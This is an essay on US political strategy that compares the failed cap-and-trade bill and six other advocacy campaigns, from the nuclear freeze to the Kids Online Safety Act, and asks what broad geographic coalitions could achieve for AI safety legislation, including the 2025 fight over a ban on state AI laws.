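The recession made any increase in energy prices harder to defend. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, David Roberts writes that he thinks the bill would have passed if the recession had come at another time or if the Senate had not had a filibuster. Skocpol answers that the House passed the bill, and both chambers passed health reform, in the same bad economy. Supporters in more states could not have prevented the recession, but they might have helped persuade voters that $3,100 a year was an exaggeration, since people are more likely to trust a neighbor than an advertisement.

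Many climate advocates, including Pooley and the climate blogger Joe Romm in another Grist article, blame Obama for putting health reform first. Roberts considers Obama's role minor because Congress made the important decisions. Loewentheil (2013), in *The Past and Future Politics of U.S. Environmental Reforms*, cites evidence that Obama chose health care partly because he saw more public support for it, including a stronger national movement. If that is right, a broader climate movement might have changed the president's priorities as well as some votes in Congress.

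Romm thinks the biggest mistake was not using budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate. In March 2009, Reid told two USCAP leaders, Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund and Jim Rogers, the head of an electricity company, that he might try it. They talked him out of it. Rogers saw the 60-vote requirement as a guarantee that the bill would suit his company. Because USCAP depended on business, it helped preserve the 60-vote requirement that later blocked its bill.

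But Reid may not have had the votes to use reconciliation. In Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol writes that more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule it out for climate legislation. Some may have objected to the procedure more than to the bill. Still, many came from states where carbon limits would be costly, and with the 60-vote rule they could avoid a difficult decision. Skocpol argues that only pressure from voters in their own states could have changed their minds.

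A broader base would probably have helped most here. Those senators were Democrats, so they could have supported the bill without breaking with their party's leaders. With reconciliation, the caucus could have lost eight of its 59 members and still had 51 votes. A few thousand organized constituents might have shown a senator from Indiana or Arkansas that climate voters there would defend him, which a national poll would not have done.

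### What carbon limits cost each district

*Carbon Geography* (Cragg, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) compares House votes on the bill with each district's carbon dioxide emissions per person, a rough measure of the bill's local cost. Districts whose representatives voted yes averaged 3.9 tons, and those whose representatives voted no averaged 7.1.

High-emission districts also tend to be poorer and more conservative, so the researchers estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They measured representatives' ideology from all their votes in that Congress.

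- Doubling a district's emissions per person lowered the chance of a yes vote by 15 percentage points.
- Doubling its average household income raised the chance by 25 points.
- Making the representative more conservative by one standard deviation, a typical difference between members, lowered the chance by 60 points.

Emissions might only have reflected something else, such as a general dislike of Obama's policies. To check, Cragg and colleagues ran the same analysis on the health reform vote, where carbon should not matter, and found no statistically significant link. But the estimate was still about half the size of the climate bill estimate and quite imprecise, so the check is only moderately reassuring. The emissions figures also assign pollution to the district where a power plant burns its fuel, even if people in another district use the electricity.

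Ideology mattered far more than emissions, which suggests that local costs were not the main obstacle in most districts. Those costs were important to Democrats from coal and oil regions, whose party wanted them to vote yes. Organized supporters can give a member a reason to accept some local cost. The 15-point effect is close to the 12 points that phone calls added in Michigan. However, that experiment involved a less controversial state bill, and a few calls would not have had the same effect on a vote that might close a power plant.

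### How Republicans turned against the bill

Republican opposition had been growing for years before the Tea Party. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress by how often they take the environmental side on important votes. Skocpol calculates that the gap between the average Democrat's score and the average Republican's grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. From the mid-1990s to 2006, the gap between Democratic and Republican voters on environmental spending was only about 10 to 15 points, so advocates who looked at polls could easily miss how far apart the parties in Congress had moved.

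Public opinion also changed quickly. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007, after Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Fox News then began regularly presenting climate science as a hoax or a left-wing cause, and concern fell, most sharply among Republicans. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) reports only that the two changes coincided. A study that Skocpol cites found that politicians' statements and votes explained more of the rise and fall in public concern than the economy did, and that severe weather had no significant effect.

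By 2010, supporting the bill could end a Republican's career. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight Republicans who had voted for it, lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate. John McCain, who had sponsored the 2003 climate bill, faced a primary challenge from the right and did not help revive the 2009 bill.

More climate supporters in Republican states would have made little difference to Republican senators if those supporters were Democrats, because the senators feared voters in their own primaries. A climate movement with many churchgoers, farmers and hunters might have protected a few of them. But it would have had to start recruiting before 2007, while the party's voters were still more open to the subject, and it would still have faced national media and donors who wanted to defeat the bill.

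### The Inflation Reduction Act

Members of Congress kept introducing carbon-pricing bills after 2010, but none became law. The next major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, mostly paid companies and households to use clean energy, with roughly $370 billion in tax credits and other support over ten years. The law fits a pattern described by the political scientists Karapin and Vogel. According to King's College London's *Unlearning climate change*, they argue that federal climate policies have passed only when they were narrow and did not impose new costs on industry.

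Democrats passed the law through reconciliation without any Republican votes. The House vote was 220 to 207, and the Senate split 50 to 50 before Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. Democrats therefore needed the vote of every Democratic senator, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a major coal state. In a television advertisement for his 2010 Senate campaign, Manchin had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. In 2021 he blocked a program that would have penalized electricity companies for moving too slowly to clean power. He agreed to the final law after private talks with Chuck Schumer.

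The passage of the Inflation Reduction Act is good evidence that a law can pass without many organized supporters in the pivotal member's state. West Virginia had no large climate movement, and Manchin won changes that helped fossil fuel producers. Activists elsewhere had spent years making climate a higher priority for Democrats, which probably helps explain why the party used one of its few chances at reconciliation for a climate bill. An AI testing law would probably not qualify for reconciliation.

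### Why local investment did not save the credits

Some supporters of the 2022 law expected it to create its own broad base of support. They thought factories and solar farms would bring jobs to places with few environmentalists, and that people there would then defend the tax credits. Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a strategy of "co-benefits", in which groups with different goals all gain from cutting emissions.

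By August 2024, E2, a business group that supports clean energy, had counted more than 330 large projects announced since the law passed, worth about $126 billion. Districts with Republican representatives had about 60 percent of the projects and 85 percent of the money.

Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress that November and included cuts to the credits in their main tax and spending bill. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking the tax committee's chair to protect energy credits. The following month, four Republican senators warned against full repeal.

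The bill passed anyway. It ended credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or be operating by the end of 2027. The cuts were worth roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years.

The final House vote, on July 3, 2025, was 218 to 214. Only two Republicans voted no, so almost all of the 21 who had signed the letter voted for the cuts. Any two of them could have defeated the bill by switching sides. In the Senate, three of the four letter writers voted yes, and the vice president had to break a tie. The fourth, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, voted no, but his main objection was to cuts in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes.

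Local interests did win some changes. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and the two senators from Iowa, which gets more than half of its electricity from wind, pushed for a later deadline for wind and solar projects. They partly succeeded, and the Senate dropped a proposed new tax on those projects. Credits for nuclear and geothermal power and batteries also lasted longer.

The letter writers were voting on the whole bill, which included tax cuts their party badly wanted and was the president's top priority. They would not defeat it to save the credits, but they may still have cared about them. Senators had removed the ban on state AI regulation from the same bill in a separate vote. Members find it much easier to protect a local interest when that doesn't require defeating their party's main bill.

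Investment also does not automatically create organized support. Many of the projects were still only plans, so they had no workers yet who could call Congress. People with jobs at a new battery plant may not know that a tax credit helped pay for it, or may vote mainly on other issues.

### How AI differs from climate

A testing law's direct costs would fall mostly on a few AI developers, so it would not noticeably raise an Ohio family's electricity bill. Opponents would have no obvious equivalent of the $3,100 claim, though they could argue that strict rules would slow the economy or help China. Coal-state Democrats had strong local reasons to vote against the climate bill, but no states would give their legislators comparable reasons to oppose a testing law. A Kansas senator, for example, could support testing at little cost to Kansas.

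The costs of AI safety legislation would also fall in different places than those of the climate bill. Climate activists were strongest in areas with low emissions, and most of the activities they wanted to limit were elsewhere. AI safety supporters mostly live near the companies they want to regulate, so members of Congress from other places have less local industry to worry about. But low local costs don't give those members a reason to act, and neither does a benefit that voters can't see.

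Skocpol wanted future climate bills to return most of the money from carbon permits to citizens as a yearly payment. At a 2013 symposium reported in Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*, the activist Mike Tidwell said that conservative Nebraska farmers didn't understand cap and trade but did understand this idea. An AI testing law raises no such money, so its supporters would have to persuade people by describing harm it might prevent, which is usually harder than promising a payment.

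AI safety advocates may also have less time than climate advocates did. Climate advocates lost in 2010 and passed a different kind of law 12 years later. The delay did harm, but they could try again. Some people who build AI expect it to become catastrophically dangerous within a few years, and if they are right, advocates who fail in 2027 may not get another chance. That strengthens Pooley's case for acting quickly with whatever allies are available, and it makes organizing before a disaster more valuable.

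AI is also less partisan than climate was in 2009. Majorities of both parties' voters want more regulation, and several AI safety bills have Republican sponsors. But climate legislation had Republican sponsors in 2003, and the party's presidential candidate still supported cap and trade in principle in 2008. Within two years, no Republican senator would back the bill. Trump called AI extinction a hoax in September 2026, which could start a similar change, although other Republicans were calling for action that same month. If Republican voters in Texas and Missouri were already organized, their senators would have more reason to keep supporting AI safety bills even if the president told the party to oppose them.

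## What did broad coalitions achieve on other issues?

Climate advocates had few organized supporters in the states they needed, but one defeat is not enough to tell whether more supporters would have changed the outcome. Six other campaigns provide a rough comparison. The nuclear freeze, gun background checks and a children's online safety bill all had wide support and determined opponents. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) had chapters across the country and fewer opponents. A protest against two anti-piracy bills succeeded within days, and a program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons became law with almost no public campaign.

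### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, the defense researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how organizers planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional associations, then the general public, and only then take the issue into elections. They turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St. Louis.

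The nuclear freeze campaign won its first victories in small places. In November 1980, local activists put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Reagan carried the same districts that day (Cortright 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. That fall it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and in 34 of 37 cities and counties. About a third of the country's voters could vote on it. By then the campaign was established in about 325 House districts, three-quarters of the total.

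Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 percent in favor of a nuclear freeze and 20 percent against. It is less clear whether people cared enough to act. Ranney (1983) calculated average turnout of 37.6 percent on the freeze questions, compared with 40.2 percent for all ballot measures in 1982. The two averages cover different sets of states, so the gap means little, but the issue evidently did not draw unusually many voters.

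The House rejected a freeze resolution in the summer of 1982, by 204 to 202. It passed one on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. Support was weakest in the South, where the campaign was also weakest. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) counts 46 of 116 members from the former Confederate states in favor, or 40 percent. In the rest of the country, 232 of 319 members voted yes, or 73 percent. The South also had many military bases and contractors, which gave its members other reasons to vote no.

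West Virginia offers the strongest evidence that local organizing worked. Freeze supporters there had chapters in twelve towns, got both houses of the state legislature to endorse the freeze, and made it an issue in the 1982 House races. Only one of the state's four representatives had voted for the freeze that summer, but after three new members took office in January, all four supported it. Democrats gained 26 House seats nationwide in the 1982 election, during a deep recession, so the new members might have won anyway. Roach and Tullos also note that West Virginia received little military spending, which made it easier for its representatives to support the freeze.

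The resolution was not binding. Opponents had weakened it during nearly 42 hours of debate with amendments, including one that would suspend any freeze if arms cuts didn't follow by a deadline. The Republican Senate rejected a similar resolution. Within a month of the House vote, both chambers approved $625 million for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. Ninety-eight of the 116 Southern representatives voted for the money. Forty-six of the 116 had voted for the freeze, so at least 28 voted for both.

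A symbolic resolution let members of Congress satisfy freeze supporters at home without giving up any weapons. Cortright explains that the organizers had foreseen this danger and had planned to spend several years building support in states and districts before asking Congress to act, but sympathetic members introduced resolutions early and the campaign had to support them. AI safety groups could face the same problem if members offer them a resolution about AI risk instead of a testing law.

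Opponents of the MX missile had more effect on weapons than the freeze did. In December 1982, Congress held up money to build the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation. The government eventually deployed 50 missiles instead of the 200 it had planned. Cortright gives part of the credit to a five-year lobbying campaign that ran alongside the freeze, though he led the disarmament group SANE in those years and is partly judging his own work. The campaign also helped stop a plan to move the missiles around the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, the Mormon Church and Nevada's Paul Laxalt, a Republican senator and close friend of Reagan's, opposed that plan, and these few local opponents may have mattered more to its defeat than millions of signatures from elsewhere.

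### Did the freeze change Reagan's diplomacy?

The campaign's defenders say its main effect was on the president. In April 1982, shortly after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that officials thought the freeze threatened congressional support for new weapons and possibly Reagan's re-election. In the fall of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner concludes that the movement and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, together pushed Reagan into serious negotiations.

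Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Reagan's military buildup continued, and the freeze had weakened before his 1984 campaign. As early as 1945, Reagan had also belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* traces most of a conciliatory 1984 speech to ideas he held before he became president. On this view, Reagan always meant to negotiate once the United States was stronger.

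*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) looked beyond Reagan to other US decisions during the Cold War about whether to enter strategic arms talks. Using statistics and case studies, it found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. Because this evidence covers several presidencies, it is more convincing than a dispute about Reagan's motives. But the Cold War had only a few large waves of protest, so the analysis rests on few independent examples.

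In a later essay, *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, Knopf (2004) calls Reagan "neither decisive nor irrelevant" to how the Cold War ended. He lists popular campaigns as one of several causes, along with Gorbachev and the flexibility of two American presidents. The freeze movement probably led Reagan to change his language and offer talks sooner. It is harder to credit the movement with the terms of the 1987 and 1991 treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, because it had faded by then.

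Peterson also describes how the White House tried to divide the coalition. Many churches supported the freeze, so officials stressed school prayer and abortion to draw religious conservatives away from the secular activists who ran the campaign. The freeze was especially vulnerable to this because it was a loose network with no clear chain of command. An AI safety coalition that includes Texas churches and California engineers would have similar disagreements that opponents could exploit.

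### Gun background checks

Background checks on gun buyers had even more support than the freeze, and the proposal would have been binding. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favored checks on all buyers. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote an amendment to require checks on sales at gun shows and online.

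The Senate voted 54 to 46 for the amendment on April 17, 2013, but it needed 60 votes to pass. Harry Reid, the majority leader, supported it but voted no so that he could bring it up again, so it had 55 supporters. The other four Democrats who voted no came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, all states that Obama had lost. If all four had supported the amendment, it would have had 59 supporters, one fewer than it needed.

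Supporters had the backing of the president, the families from Newtown and a coalition of more than 900 mayors, but they lacked long-established local groups. Shannon Watts had started Moms Demand Action from her home in Indiana the day after the shooting, so the group was four months old at the time of the vote. The National Rifle Association (NRA) was founded in 1871 and had state associations, affiliated clubs and, by its own count, about five million members.

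Gun-rights supporters were more committed than gun-control supporters. In a January 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 23 percent of people who put gun rights first had at some time given money to a group that took a position on gun policy, compared with 5 percent of those who put gun control first. The two sides were about the same size, so the gun-rights side had roughly four times as many donors. Many gun owners told pollsters they supported background checks, but few would have called a senator to ask for them.

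Senator Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota voted against expanding background checks for gun buyers in 2013. She said afterward that she had heard overwhelmingly from her constituents and had a duty to represent them, though polls suggested that most North Dakotans favored the checks. If her account is accurate, she followed the people who contacted her office rather than the majority in the polls. Senators may also cite constituents to justify a vote they would have cast anyway.

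Toomey also said some Republicans voted no because they did not want to be seen helping Obama. The 60-vote requirement mattered too. The amendment had majority support in the Senate, though the Republican House might well have ignored it if it had passed. It is also unclear whether members were right to fear voting yes. Two of the four Democrats who voted no, Mark Begich of Alaska and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, ran for re-election in 2014 and lost anyway. So did Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina, who had voted yes.

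In 2022, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun law. It required closer checks on buyers under 21, a much smaller change than the 2013 amendment would have made. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. By then Moms Demand Action had chapters in every state, and legal and financial trouble had weakened the NRA. Either development could have helped the bill pass, and so could its narrower scope.

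### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with previous drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. By the mid-1980s, MADD had more than 300 local chapters. Volunteers supported victims, monitored how judges treated offenders in court, and lobbied state legislators. The Communication Initiative, which publishes summaries of research on social campaigns, describes MADD as arguably responsible for hundreds of changes to state and federal law.

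The best-known of these is the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984. States set their own drinking ages, and many had lowered them in the 1970s. The law withheld 5 percent of a state's federal highway money in the first year, and 10 percent after that, if people under 21 could legally buy alcohol there. The Senate approved the plan by 81 to 16. Reagan at first objected that it interfered with the states, but signed it in July. Every state had complied by 1988.

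The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson, who studied why the movement against drunk driving grew so fast, called it a consensus movement in a 1992 essay. The goals of such a movement have wide support in a community and little or no organized opposition, so it can get help from existing institutions. Police departments, schools, churches and television stations will help a group that opposes drunk driving, but few of them would help one that took a side on gun control.

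In a 1996 study of local groups against drunk driving, McCarthy and Wolfson found that leaders' effort made a large difference. Groups whose leaders worked more hours tended to have more members, volunteers and money, though success may also have encouraged the leaders to work harder. In *Understanding activist leadership effort in the movement opposing drinking and driving*, Dorius and McCarthy found that helping victims and running a more complex organization were among the strongest predictors of how many hours leaders worked. Their full model explained 45 percent of the variation in hours among leaders.

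Helping victims gave chapter leaders something useful to do every week, even when no bill was pending. Groups worried about a future AI catastrophe have no victims to help. Other groups work with families harmed by chatbots, but those families may want different laws from the ones meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Other factors besides MADD's chapters helped pass the drinking-age law. A commission that Reagan appointed had already recommended using highway money to make states raise the age. Researchers had linked lower drinking ages to more crashes among young drivers. James Howard of New Jersey, who sponsored the plan in the House, chaired the committee that handled highway bills. Nearly half the states already had a drinking age of 21, so the law didn't require them to change anything. Brewers and restaurants objected, but the people who lost most were 18- to 20-year-olds, few of whom voted.

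This makes it hard to tell how much the chapters added. They probably did the most to turn drunk driving from a private misfortune into a political issue, and to make voting no embarrassing in almost every state. As with mothers' pensions, though, the reform required little of business, and MADD did not have to defeat an industry defending its main product.

### Nunn–Lugar

The Soviet Union was breaking up in the fall of 1991, with about 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. Experts feared that some would end up with new governments, criminals or terrorists. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted to use part of the US defense budget to help secure and destroy the weapons. Nunn was not known as a peace activist. In 1983, Roach and Tullos had named him as a senator who talked about disarmament while supporting new missiles.

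Senator Sam Nunn's first attempt to send aid to Moscow failed. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed $1 billion, but voters were worried about a recession at home and members of Congress did not want to explain the spending to them. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in November.

Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, and a small group of specialists. A Harvard team that included Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, had just finished a study of what could happen to the weapons. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had supported the work and helped bring the experts and senators together. Carter briefed a bipartisan group of senators over breakfast on November 21. Four days later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller plan that included $400 million for dealing with the weapons. The House agreed, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in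 December, though his administration had shown little enthusiasm.

The program helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. No mass movement had asked for the law, and most voters had probably never heard of it.

Of the six cases, Nunn–Lugar best supports the view that insiders are enough. It fits the theory of lobbying as free help, because the experts gave influential senators facts and a workable plan when they needed them. It is less useful as a model for a testing law. The money came from an existing budget, no American industry stood to lose, and an attempted coup in Moscow that August had already alarmed the senators. Nunn and Lugar also had reputations on defense that nobody in Congress yet has on AI. Finally, Congress had to approve funds for a program abroad, a much smaller step than imposing duties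 on powerful companies at home.

### The Stop Online Piracy Act

The protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act in January 2012 also succeeded quickly, but it involved millions of people. The House bill and its Senate companion, the PROTECT IP Act, would have let the government and copyright owners act against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. The film and music industries and the US Chamber of Commerce supported both bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the Senate bill in May 2011.

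Small groups such as Fight for the Future and Demand Progress started the opposition and asked websites to close or display a protest on January 18. Wikipedia closed for the day, which gave the groups an enormous audience. Google said that more than seven million people signed its petition. Wikipedia also let visitors look up their representatives by zip code. Because internet users live in every district, offices that would have ignored a caller from California got calls from their own constituents.

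But the bills were already in trouble. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had put a hold on the Senate version as soon as it left committee. On January 14, four days before the protest, the White House said it would not support a bill that endangered the way the internet works. By then, both chief sponsors had agreed to drop or reconsider the provision engineers disliked most, which would have blocked websites' addresses. Google and other companies had been lobbying against the bills for months. The protest probably turned bills that needed changes into ones that nobody wanted to defend, but the protesters had wealthy allies and supporters in government.

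The groups could not easily repeat their earlier success. In 2018, many of them opposed a bill to make websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking, because they thought it would lead sites to remove lawful speech. The Senate passed it 97 to 2. Large technology companies had dropped their opposition by then, and few members wanted to appear soft on trafficking. The millions of people who had signed a petition in 2012 also did not belong to an organization that could mobilize them again.

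### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) resembles an AI safety bill more than the other five do. It would give social media companies a duty of care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. Its sponsors come from both parties, and it would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies. It has had to pass through the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, who took part in the AI talks of September 2026.

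Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in 2022 and reintroduced it in the next Congress, in 2023. Its best-known advocates were parents from many states whose children had died after online bullying, drug sales or sexual extortion. They worked with national groups such as Fairplay and ParentsTogether, visited members' offices and brought photographs of their children to hearings. The parents were few, but few members of Congress would refuse to see a grieving parent from their own state or district.

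The Senate passed the bill by 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, but House leaders never brought it to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson and civil liberties groups raised concerns about free speech. The groups feared that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid lawsuits. Technology companies also lobbied hard against the bill. It died when that Congress ended, and its sponsors had to start again in 2025.

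On June 29, 2026, the House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against some harms but leaves out the duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). House leaders had used suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill passed with 11 votes more than the 256 it needed. To win Democratic support, its Republican sponsor had agreed to let states keep stricter laws. Preemption is also one of the main disputes over AI bills, so this compromise is a useful precedent.

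Blumenthal had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on August 5, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Blumenthal then asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that by October 9, members of both chambers were treating the duty of care as a red line.

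After the election, some senators turned to another route. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a measure in the Senate's annual defense bill, separate from KOSA, that would make it easier for victims of online child sexual exploitation to sue platforms. If KOSA does not become law before January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce it for a fourth time. Democrats will then control the House, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, would normally be in line to chair the committee. But he negotiated the House compromise, so a Democratic majority does not guarantee a duty of care.

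The 91 Senate votes for KOSA in 2024 may overstate how strongly senators felt. Voting for children's safety is popular, and senators could do so knowing that the House might stop the bill. Some opponents also sincerely disagree with the bill on free speech grounds, and having more parents in more districts would not change that. The parents' campaign made it hard for the House to do nothing, but it lacked the influence to decide what the House bill would say. The House left out the part of KOSA that the companies objected to most.

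### Comparing the six

The entries in this table are rough judgments. "Elite access" means help from influential members of Congress, officials or experts, and "cost to opponents" means what they stood to lose if the campaign won.

| Campaign | Geographic breadth | Elite access | Organized opposition | Cost to opponents | Binding law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Wide, weaker in the South | Good in Congress, poor in the White House | Strong | High | No |
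| Drinking age, 1984 | Wide, with chapters | Good | Weak | Low | Yes |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | Almost none | Very good | Weak | Low | Yes |
| Against anti-piracy bills, 2012 | Very wide, for a few days | Good | Strong | Moderate | Not sought (it stopped two bills) |
| Gun background checks, 2013 | Wide in polls, few local groups | Good | Strong, in most states | Moderate | No |
| KOSA, 2022–26 | Wide, but few active parents | Good in the Senate, weaker in the House | Strong | High | Not so far |

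In four of the six cases, the side that wanted no new law has prevailed so far. Opponents of the freeze, of background checks and of KOSA each stopped a proposal that most of the public supported, and internet users stopped one that had started with strong support in Congress. The rules favor this outcome because opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws also fits this pattern, since AI safety groups were then on the blocking side.

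The two campaigns that won binding laws both faced weak opposition and asked little of their opponents. One had hundreds of chapters, but the other had a few experts and two respected senators, so a broad base was not always necessary. It was also not sufficient, because the freeze campaign had activists in about 325 districts and got only a symbolic resolution. Elite access does not explain the results either, because every campaign had some.

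A testing law would face organized, wealthy opponents who think they have a lot to lose. None of the six campaigns passed a binding law under those conditions. The table also has no campaign with a narrow base and strong opponents, which is roughly AI safety's position now. The climate bill comes closest, and it failed too, but the comparison cannot show how much a broader base would improve the odds.

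Six cases are too few to separate one cause from another. Even if breadth, elite access, opposition and cost could each only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and six campaigns can cover at most six. The choice of cases also matters. People remember Nunn–Lugar because it worked, but dozens of sensible bills that experts drafted for a friendly senator died in committee and were forgotten. A sample that fairly represented such failures would probably make insider campaigns look less successful.

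Hindsight also affects the table's entries. The opposition to a higher drinking age looks weak partly because it lost. In early 1984 it included brewers, restaurants and the president, and if Reagan had vetoed the bill, historians might now call it formidable. The outcomes in the last column also depend on the date chosen. In 1985 the nuclear freeze campaign looked like a complete failure, but by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy thousands of nuclear weapons.

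## What have broad coalitions achieved on AI legislation so far?

Broad coalitions have stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they have not persuaded it to pass an AI safety law of its own. In the older campaigns, too, the side that wanted no new law usually won. In the AI fights, the groups that want regulation have often been the ones that opposed new legislation, because they were defending existing state laws.

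### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed the Republicans' main tax and spending bill by 215 to 214. One clause barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition to the clause grew only after the House had voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

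Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, who included legislators from seven states, replied in their letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, that Congress had no AI law to replace the state ones, so the choice was between state rules and almost none. They also thought the ban conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. That argument is weaker, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and has overridden state laws in many industries.

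In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter to Congress opposing the ban, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, led by legislators from South Carolina and South Dakota. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already sent their own letter. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a former press secretary to Trump, and 16 other Republican governors also wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban.

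The legislators' letter averaged about five signers per state. Five state legislators matter more to a US senator than five ordinary callers because they know local donors and reporters, and one of them may someday run for the senator's seat.

AI safety groups helped organize this opposition but did not make up most of it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group led by Brad Carson, helped organize the legislators' letter, along with child-safety groups such as Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The signers wrote mainly about threats to children, scams aimed at older people, and changes at work, so most could sign without having an opinion about AI catastrophes.

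### Marsha Blackburn and Tennessee

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a local reason to oppose the ban on enforcing state AI laws. It threatened to undo Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which protects musicians and others from AI imitations of their voices. Nashville's music industry had pushed for the act. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the country singer Martina McBride testified about AI fakes, Blackburn said Congress should not block such state protections until it had passed its own. She was also a leading sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and five weeks after the vote on the ban she announced she was running for governor.

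Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's chief defender in the Senate, tried to win Blackburn over. They agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions for some laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. Woolf reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts a popular right-wing show, was among those who contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. She withdrew from the deal after about a day, then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1.

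Blackburn was probably the pivotal member. The ban was part of a reconciliation bill, so its supporters did not need 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so the amendment needed four Republicans to reach 51. Woolf names Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as Republicans who had rebelled against the ban. With only those three, the amendment would have failed on a 50–50 tie. However, other Republicans may privately have been ready to vote for it.

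None of those four senators represents a state where the AI safety community is concentrated. Tennessee musicians could give Blackburn a reason to defend their state's music industry, which AI safety groups in California could not have done. This is the best evidence so far that a cause benefits from allies with local interests in states far from its base.

### How much opposition the 99–1 vote shows

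The Senate was more divided over the ban than the nearly unanimous vote suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realized around one in the morning that the ban didn't have enough votes to survive. After that, a Republican who voted for the ban would have angered his governor and gained nothing. Cruz himself voted for the amendment to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. As many as 48 of the 52 Republicans who voted for the amendment might have voted to keep the ban if it had had a majority.

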